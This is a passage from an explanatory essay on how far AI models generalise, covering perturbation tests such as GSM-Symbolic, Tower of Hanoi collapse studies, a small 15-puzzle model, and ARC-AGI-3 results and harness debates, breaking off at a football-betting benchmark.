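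The retrained network, however, failed on every SCAN command that required a longer sequence of actions than it had practised. On COGS, a benchmark that turns English sentences into logical formulas, it failed completely on three kinds of new and more complex sentence. It probably did better with long answers in the invented language because its training tasks there had included answers of up to eight circles. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task falls within the distribution of training tasks, even if its questions fall outside the range of the examples given with it. They do not expect meta-learning alone to enable a standard network to generalise beyond that distribution, although their best network inferred some kinds of rule that it had not practised.

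Both sides can cite this result. The network composes answers, and in a sense it composes procedures, since no training task contained that exact language. But it seems to assemble them with a general method it practised 100,000 times, and it has no alternative when a sentence needs a different method. Marcus's objection about odd numbers applies here too, since a person who understands "walk twice" needs no practice to walk nine times. Lake and Baroni reply in part that people practise too. Small children can't combine functions as adults do, and mathematics and programming take years of schooling.

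Large language models are trained on so many kinds of task that the boundary of their training distribution is much harder to locate. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes ORBIT, a method that gives a language model additional training in the style of RL². The model plays several rounds of a game and can look back at the earlier ones. It was then tested on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which was part of this additional training, and it adapted from round to round better than models trained on single rounds. This is good evidence that a model can transfer a habit of learning from one game to another, but weaker evidence that it can devise a strategy from scratch, because its original training text very probably included discussion of Mastermind.

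Memory can also help a fixed model considerably on practical tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 109 tasks in four environments, including repairing software and correcting database queries. Tasks in the same environment share many features, so experience with one can help with the next. The model succeeded in 28.8 per cent of cases on average without any record of earlier tasks, and in 49.4 per cent with the best way of keeping that experience in its context. The model was the same in both conditions, so solutions memorised during training can't easily account for the difference. Changing the weights between tasks helped less on its own, but their results suggest that it can teach a model to make better use of the experience in its context.

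## Language models on altered versions of familiar problems

A language model that answers a well-known question correctly may have worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training text, and an ordinary test does not distinguish the two. This is a serious problem for models trained on much of the internet, where popular test questions appear with their solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) gives a likely example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with new problems every year. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so the newer set was probably no harder, but language models scored lower on it. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, and some of their answers may have been in the models' training data.

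A perturbation test can help show whether a model is recalling a solution or working one out, but how well depends on the change. New names and numbers make a memorised answer useless, but memorised steps still work. A model that has seen "add the two days, then double" many times can apply it to any numbers. To test for memorised steps too, a tester has to change a rule, add a fact that might not matter, or make the problem longer than any published example.

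### New numbers in school arithmetic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates that a program could fill with different names and numbers. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute call from a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31, and a version with other prices requires the same steps. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models, keeping the numbers close to the original range so that harder sums wouldn't explain a drop in accuracy.

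The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of these models. Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B are small models, and the two o1 models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
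| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems did little to lower the stronger models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the performance of all models dropped, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher on the new versions than on the 100 original problems. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

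For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of its range of scores on the new versions. The team suggests that some originals had leaked into the training data. That may be right, but the 21 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would show the same pattern even without a leak.

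A model that gets 85 per cent of questions right in the long run will usually score between 78 and 92 on a set of 100. The statistical test used by Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected to this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops in score are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models had memorised particular answers.

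Adding conditions had a larger effect. In one variant of the phone question, the call becomes cheaper again after 25 minutes and any bill above $10 gets a 25 per cent discount, which makes the answer $18. The added conditions make the question harder, so some drop in score is not a sign of brittleness. Still, Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than half, while o1-preview did as well as before.

### Details that should and shouldn't matter

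The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training examples contained only the information needed for the solution. If so, using every number is a shortcut, like following the light in the robot's training building, because it works on almost every school problem. When the team put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt before the altered one, most of the models they report on did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

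Some of these questions are arguably unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, because a donation doesn't change the price. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might do the same, since teachers rarely mention a donation for no reason, but the study has no scores from pupils. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. When a question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview calculated last year's bill.

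All these models are now obsolete, so we can't infer from their scores how often a 2026 model would subtract the small kiwis. The trend within the study is encouraging. Compared with scores on the other altered questions, the irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 63 points and o1-preview's by only 15. Repeating the test on current models would be less informative than it was in 2024, because Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and questions, and any later model may have been trained on them.

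Newer chatbots have made the opposite mistake, ignoring a detail that should have decided the answer. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, a few months after systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Walking is the right answer to nearly every question about a 50-metre trip, but in this case the car had to get to the shop too. One anecdote can't establish a failure rate, however, and a company can easily correct the answer to one question once it becomes famous. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that, in spring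 2026, models also mistook unfamiliar interactive games for Breakout or Tetris.

### Making a puzzle longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple kept the rules of a puzzle the same and increased its size. Their best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

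2ⁿ − 1 moves

or 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. One method works for every size: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. A person who understands this for four disks needs no new idea for ten, only patience.

The team also used a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, one about rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a program.

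On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. On the easiest puzzles, versions of the same models without the long reasoning did equally well or better. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but neither version could solve the largest ones. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

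Marcus took this to confirm his long-held view. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he called it "truly embarrassing" that language models can't reliably solve a puzzle whose solution is freely available online as code. He noted that Claude solved the seven-disk version less than 80 per cent of the time and the eight-disk version almost never.

### What the critics got right

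Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. His clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on these larger versions against the models. They have since removed them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four moves.

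Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. He cites a model that stopped partway through a Hanoi solution and wrote that the pattern continues. Each move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came at about eight disks, and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. This may explain some failures, but it does not explain why, with eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake after about 40 of the 255 moves.

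In a small experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a computer program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Their programs were nearly always right, and he concluded that the models understand the method. But the puzzle is an especially weak test of this, because programs that solve it are so common that a model could reproduce one from memory. This is partly why Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools. They compare asking for code to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration.

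### Slips that add up

A collapse at a certain size seems to suggest that the model lacked a general method, but simple arithmetic shows why it need not. Suppose a model follows the right method and makes each move correctly with probability *p*. If a single mistake ruins the solution, its chance of success is

P(success) = *p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right would solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73 per cent of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28 per cent and the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it would succeed about 3 times in 100,000. A careful person writing out those moves without a board might not do much better.

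To test whether random word choice causes the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next token. It still failed at eight disks. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but not the slips in the formula, because the move a network rates most probable can also be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner version of the experiment. The puzzle always had ten disks, and only the number of moves the model had to write down varied. The disks had random labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy declined with the number of moves in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

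However, Claude's results on the original puzzle fell faster than a constant slip rate would predict. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so at a constant rate, a model that solves seven disks 80 per cent of the time should solve eight about 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Claude almost never solved eight. It also once went wrong within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle, but made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disk one. Slips must therefore become more frequent as the stack grows, perhaps because there are more disks to track.

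*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a model losing track of a puzzle. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and then put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3, which is illegal. It continued with illegal moves and gave the puzzle as solved at move 63, which is the number of moves needed for six disks. Seven disks take 127.

Researchers need a problem with no published solution to find out whether models have a method but fail to carry it out. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generated such problems at random in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. In each problem, a hidden formula turns a row of zeros and ones into a label, 0 or 1. Each of the formula's many terms is active if certain digits in the row are all 1, and the label is 1 if an odd number of terms are active. The model receives the first *g* terms and some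 labelled rows, and has to find the next term. It can do this by checking which known terms are active in each row, cancelling their effect on the label, and looking for the digits that explain what remains.

A larger *g* requires more checking but no new idea and no more rows. The model also receives the correct earlier terms each time, so errors can't carry over from previous steps. Even so, accuracy collapsed as *g* grew, at smaller values of *g* in small models than in the strongest ones tested. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

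This answers the complaint about Lawsen's experiment, because a model can't have memorised a formula that somebody has just generated. It suggests that the models could often find a suitable procedure but could not reliably carry out a long one in text. Shojaee and colleagues would reply that running code is not reasoning. The difference may not matter to someone who has to rely on the system, as long as the harness lets the model run code. Koplow and colleagues also cite OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that reasoning models can go beyond their training data. If the solution is correct, the model can't have simply recalled it.

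The collapse persisted in newer models working without tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small versions and fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50 per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

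Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as difficulty increases and that a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching. But the formula they use for accumulated slips predicts a sharp collapse even for a system that follows the right method throughout. The lack of improvement across puzzles is a better sign of brittleness, since a general ability to search and check should help with more than one puzzle.

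Accumulated slips also do not easily explain the failure on River Crossing with three pairs. The solution takes only 11 moves, and Claude managed 31 moves on Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, although each move in River Crossing requires a harder choice. Shojaee and colleagues think that models have had little practice with large versions of River Crossing because these are rare online. But the three-pair version closely resembles the much-studied missionaries and cannibals puzzles, so rarity is a doubtful explanation for this failure.

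### A model that fails on the easiest boards

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of large models, so arguments about what those models have practised soon become guesswork. In September 2026, the science writer Aatish Bhatia trained a small model, whose practice is known, on the 15 puzzle (*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia 2026). In this puzzle, the player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

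Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sequence of 17 possible symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols in a sequence describe the starting board. The symbols after that show which tile to move at each step, and the full stop means that the puzzle is solved. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional program, and trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in the resulting sequences. He used no other text to train the model.

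The model solved 2,996 of 3,000 new boards with exactly the moves the teacher would have made. It solved two more by a different route and failed on the other two. It can't have memorised these solutions, because the test boards were not among the million it was trained on, and the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

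The training distribution explains this result. A random board is almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is 20 moves or fewer from the solution, so a training set of a million boards most likely contained none that easy. The model did nearly perfectly on boards like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier ones. People, by contrast, learn to solve easy boards before hard ones.

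The model had encountered nearly solved boards a million times, though, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. It had learned to finish the puzzle from such a board after a long series of moves, but not when the same board appeared at the start. A person sees both cases as the same situation and needs only one rule. The model evidently learned rules that depended on how it had reached the position, and nothing in its training penalised this.

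This result shows that a system that can solve hard problems may still fail on easy ones. Neither "memorised" nor "understood" describes the model well. It had learned a procedure that worked on trillions of boards it had never seen, but the procedure was less general than a person would assume from watching it play. As with Marcus's odd numbers, adding the missing cases to the training set would presumably have corrected the failure.

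Large models have not mastered puzzles of this kind without tools either. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on the three-by-three version. Telling them about their mistakes raised the success rate for some combinations of model and prompt, but many of the successful solutions were long.

### From small models to large ones

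Bhatia's model writes only moves, whereas a reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether these steps reflect a general method. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question, and the models' reasoning became unreliable as these moved away from the training data. The researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

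Large models may behave similarly, because they also learn by predicting text and also struggle when a solution has to be much longer than usual. But the small models may be brittle only because their training was narrow. Lake and Baroni's network was also tiny, and varied practice made it much more flexible. The "mirage" study therefore can't establish that a large model, trained on a vast range of tasks, reasons only by imitation. It shows that fluent intermediate steps are poor evidence of a general method, because a model can learn to write them without having one.

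Large models are hard to test directly because it is difficult to determine which questions their training covered. Experiments like Bhatia's avoid this problem, but only by using a model much simpler than the ones people want to understand.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Bhatia's model learned purely by imitation. At every step, training raised the probability of the teacher's next move. Developers also use imitation to improve a language model after its initial training, which they call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learning to solve puzzles can be rewarded for a route the teacher would never take, and practises dealing with the positions its own mistakes create.

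Chu and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation (supervised fine-tuning) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks with text and images, including navigation through visual scenes. After training, they changed the rules or the appearance of the tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over what they had learned to the altered versions, while those trained by imitation tended to fit the training rules and did not generalise. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' ability to recognise what was in images. But it worked only after some imitation had taught the models to give their answers in a consistent format.

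The title of that study is too sweeping as a general law. The CoinRun and Atari agents also learned by reinforcement, and many failed when colours changed or the coin was moved. If Bhatia's model were rewarded for every board it solved, but all its boards were random, it would still rarely start from an easy one. The quality of the examples also matters in imitation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers can, in some cases, match or surpass those trained by reinforcement, and proposes filtering the training examples to close the remaining gap.

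Reinforcement learning may also help explain why current models are so uneven. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness, argues that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, because developers can then reward correct attempts automatically. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that this favours code and mathematics over writing or consulting. His account fits the contrast between the Olympiad problems and the trip to the repair shop. But he also notes that many people judge AI by free products that run on outdated models, so some of the apparent unevenness may come from comparing different models.

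## Agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games. Unlike in the Tower of Hanoi and the 15 puzzle, the player doesn't know the rules or the goal at the start. A language model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit its moves. It has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning.

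Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the prior knowledge that players need. They have to know that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that shapes can be rotated or enclosed, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They tested random button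 presses for up to a million steps to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player past the introductory level.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. These private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones. Scores on the public games are easy to inflate, which the foundation demonstrated by publishing a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

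### Counting actions

The score measures how many actions an agent needs, compared with people who are seeing the game for the first time. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that completes the level in 40 scores 25 per cent. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level, or 100 actions in this example, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 per cent.

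Reasoning between moves does not lower an agent's score, however long it takes. The score therefore follows Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but it counts only the experience the agent gains inside the game.

Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 and the last for 6/21. An agent that completes the first two levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 14 per cent, although it has finished a third of the levels. An agent can therefore make some progress and still score very low.

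Descriptions of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player, partly because a single lucky run could set the earlier standard. The current technical report uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level or, if their number is even, the higher of the middle two counts. An agent can now also score up to 115 per cent on a level, which lets it make up for a weak one, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

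### How people can solve every game and still average 48 per cent

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games refers to this standard.

In the records for the public games, 145 of 342 individual attempts (42 per cent) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The foundation uses codes for its games because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

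OpenAI used these records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. To see how such a figure can arise, suppose ten people try a level and six complete it, in 12, 15, 18, 20, 30 and 40 actions. The baseline is then 20 actions. The three fastest players get the maximum of 115 per cent, the next three get 100, 44 and 25 per cent, and the four who gave up get nothing. The average across all ten is 51 per cent.

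An AI system that scores 100 per cent has roughly matched the median finisher on every level of every game. People who failed a level don't count towards that standard, so the system has done much better than a typical person. Because some people fail levels, a system that scores 1 per cent isn't failing at something everybody finds easy.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. In a preview competition the summer before, a much simpler system scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Its convolutional network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the system tried those actions. The games and scoring rules have changed since, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests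 that persistent, informed trial and error worked better than anything the language models did at that point.

Around the start of June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 7.8 per cent. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's usual conditions and 99.9 per cent under conditions closer to those in OpenAI's own products. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both results at the end of October.

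ARC Prize changed its instructions to the models after testing the six earlier ones. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the new wording explicitly invites a model to write notes for its later turns. The foundation didn't retest the earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, and some of them might have done better with the new wording. But the change is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent.

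The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, report that an older model, Opus 5, solved every level when it could search a log of the game and write its own programs. This is the company's own figure, and if it comes from the public games, it is weaker evidence than a score on the private ones.

### Winning a level on a wrong theory

The low scores of spring 2026 are informative because the foundation recorded every move along with the model's written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns of failure.

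Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two observations into a plan, and it scored nothing.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout. In other cases, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and CoinRun. They inferred how the whole game worked from a visual resemblance. Prior knowledge, which helps people in most video games, hindered the models here by leading them to use their actions testing moves that made sense only in the other game.

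In the remaining pattern, the model won a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions. It wrote in its reasoning that a click teleported the character, which was wrong, but the level was forgiving enough for the clicks to work anyway. Level 2 required the player to push objects and match shapes. By then Opus had turned its mistaken theory into a rule, "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered. Opus scored 2.04 per cent for the game. With seven levels, level 1 is worth 1/28 of the total, so the score implies that the human baseline was about 28 actions. Opus therefore came fairly close to human efficiency on level 1 despite misunderstanding the game.

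Ten people also tried ka59. Three finished the game, but five got no further than Opus did, including three who never completed level 1. This makes it less likely that a collapse on level 2 is peculiar to machines. The records contain only moves, so we can't tell from them whether the players also had a wrong theory.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and stick to it after it stopped working. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis of GPT-5.5 relies on a separate run in which the foundation prompted it to describe its thinking.

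### Rigidity or lost memory

Engineers at OpenAI studied similar records of GPT-5.6 Sol and instead blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness, which controls what the model can remember (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Sol writes private reasoning before each move, and the official harness discarded it after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but without the reasoning it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 boards of 4,096 cells each, while people need about 50 actions for level 6 of the game vc33 alone.

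OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Sol had the same weights in both tests, so the 25-point difference can't come from what it learned in training. Sol performed below its competence because it was tested without memory, and OpenAI supported this explanation properly by restoring the memory and measuring the result. Even with memory, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so memory wasn't the only problem.

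It is less clear whether the explanation applies to the two earlier models. GPT-5.5 kept starting over with new theories, as would be expected of a player that forgets its reasoning after every move. Opus 4.7's failure in ka59 is harder to explain this way, because it held on to a theory for too long, and retaining its reasoning might even have made that worse.

According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it produces official scores under standard conditions, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. If every company could choose its own harness, a difference between two scores might reflect the engineers' work more than the models' abilities.

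Its own experiments show how large this effect can be. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, and then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, tr87. On another, bp35, the model scored nothing with or without it. Human designers had evidently built in strategies that suited some games and not others. (The success on tr87 also shows that the model could read the boards, which it received as text, so perception wasn't the obstacle there.)

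A harness with built-in strategies is very different from a setting that only preserves the model's earlier reasoning. Noqta, a technology website, reports that Chollet drew a similar distinction and would exclude harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general-purpose settings available to every customer.

The official harness treats different models alike, but it is also not neutral between models and people. The foundation stresses that both received identical information, which is true of the instructions. But models lost their reasoning after every action, while human testers kept theirs. The harness is therefore a reasonable way to compare models with one another, but a poor way to decide whether they learn as flexibly as people.

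The foundation now publishes two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that a company designed for its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

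| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra solved nearly everything at every setting when its memory was intact, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. When it had only its own notes, it needed a great deal of reasoning to get past 60 per cent. For this model, the lower score therefore mainly reflects the difficulty of deciding what to write down. Knowing what to write down is a real ability, and the foundation believes a generally intelligent system should have it, though a person playing with a notebook and no other memory would probably find it difficult too.

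### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes in the Standard harness are mostly in a shorthand it devised during each game. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured bars, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan, and the first number in each step is the bar's colour. Other notes list the position of each control on the screen, or record the turn, the player's location and direction, and whether the player is carrying anything.

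These notes amount to a written world model. They connect the effects of actions to the goal, which Opus 4.7 never did in its attempt at cd82, even though it saw what two keys did. Opus 5 had already partly developed this approach. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

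With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. Since the baseline comes from people who completed the level, Astra was more efficient than most of the successful players. The foundation found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

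This counts against the strongest form of Marcus's view and fits Chollet's expectation that a model can cope with novelty if it can reason and remember during the test. Astra learned each game in context, while its weights stayed fixed.

Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games used to test commercial models, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The action count also leaves out everything Astra did in training, so Sutskever's complaint about how much practice models need remains unanswered.

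The foundation also let Astra write and run programs, in a harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this run provides little evidence about whether Astra learns better than people. It illustrates how a fixed network can gain new abilities during a task by storing them as programs outside itself.

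### How far the result reaches

Some of Astra's skill may come from preparation for this kind of test. The foundation suspects that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on its two older benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A company could generate millions of puzzles in the same style and train a model on its successful solutions. This training might cover so many of the possible puzzles that the test would no longer require much adaptation.

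The same strategy could work for games. Twenty-five examples have been public since March, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the strategy because they can't inspect what Astra was trained on. The private games offer some protection because their mechanics differ from those of the public ones. Even a model that had practised on a million similar games would have to work out the rules of the next one. DeepMind's AdA agent had to do this after 25 billion training tasks, and it adapted to new tasks, but only of a familiar kind. Astra's score would be evidence of the same limited flexibility if it had such practice, and much more impressive if it had none.

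The games are also unusually orderly. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one try can settle a question that would take dozens in a noisy world. Every game also has a definite goal and end. These conditions suit an agent that keeps precise notes and reasons carefully from them. Its notes would be less reliable if the same button worked only on some days, or if its effect changed gradually over a year. The foundation itself points out the games' limits and doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

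### A season of football bets

Betting on football has both of these difficulties. A good bet often loses, and a team that was strong in August may be weak by March. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) took language models through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. The models had a starting sum, three decades of results, detailed player statistics and a computer for building forecasting programs. They received the bookmakers' odds for each match, placed their bets, and then got the results and new data. Unlike the players of ARC-AGI-3, they were given the goal, which was to make their money grow as much as possible over the season, but they were not told how to achieve it.

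The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake:

share = (*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *r*

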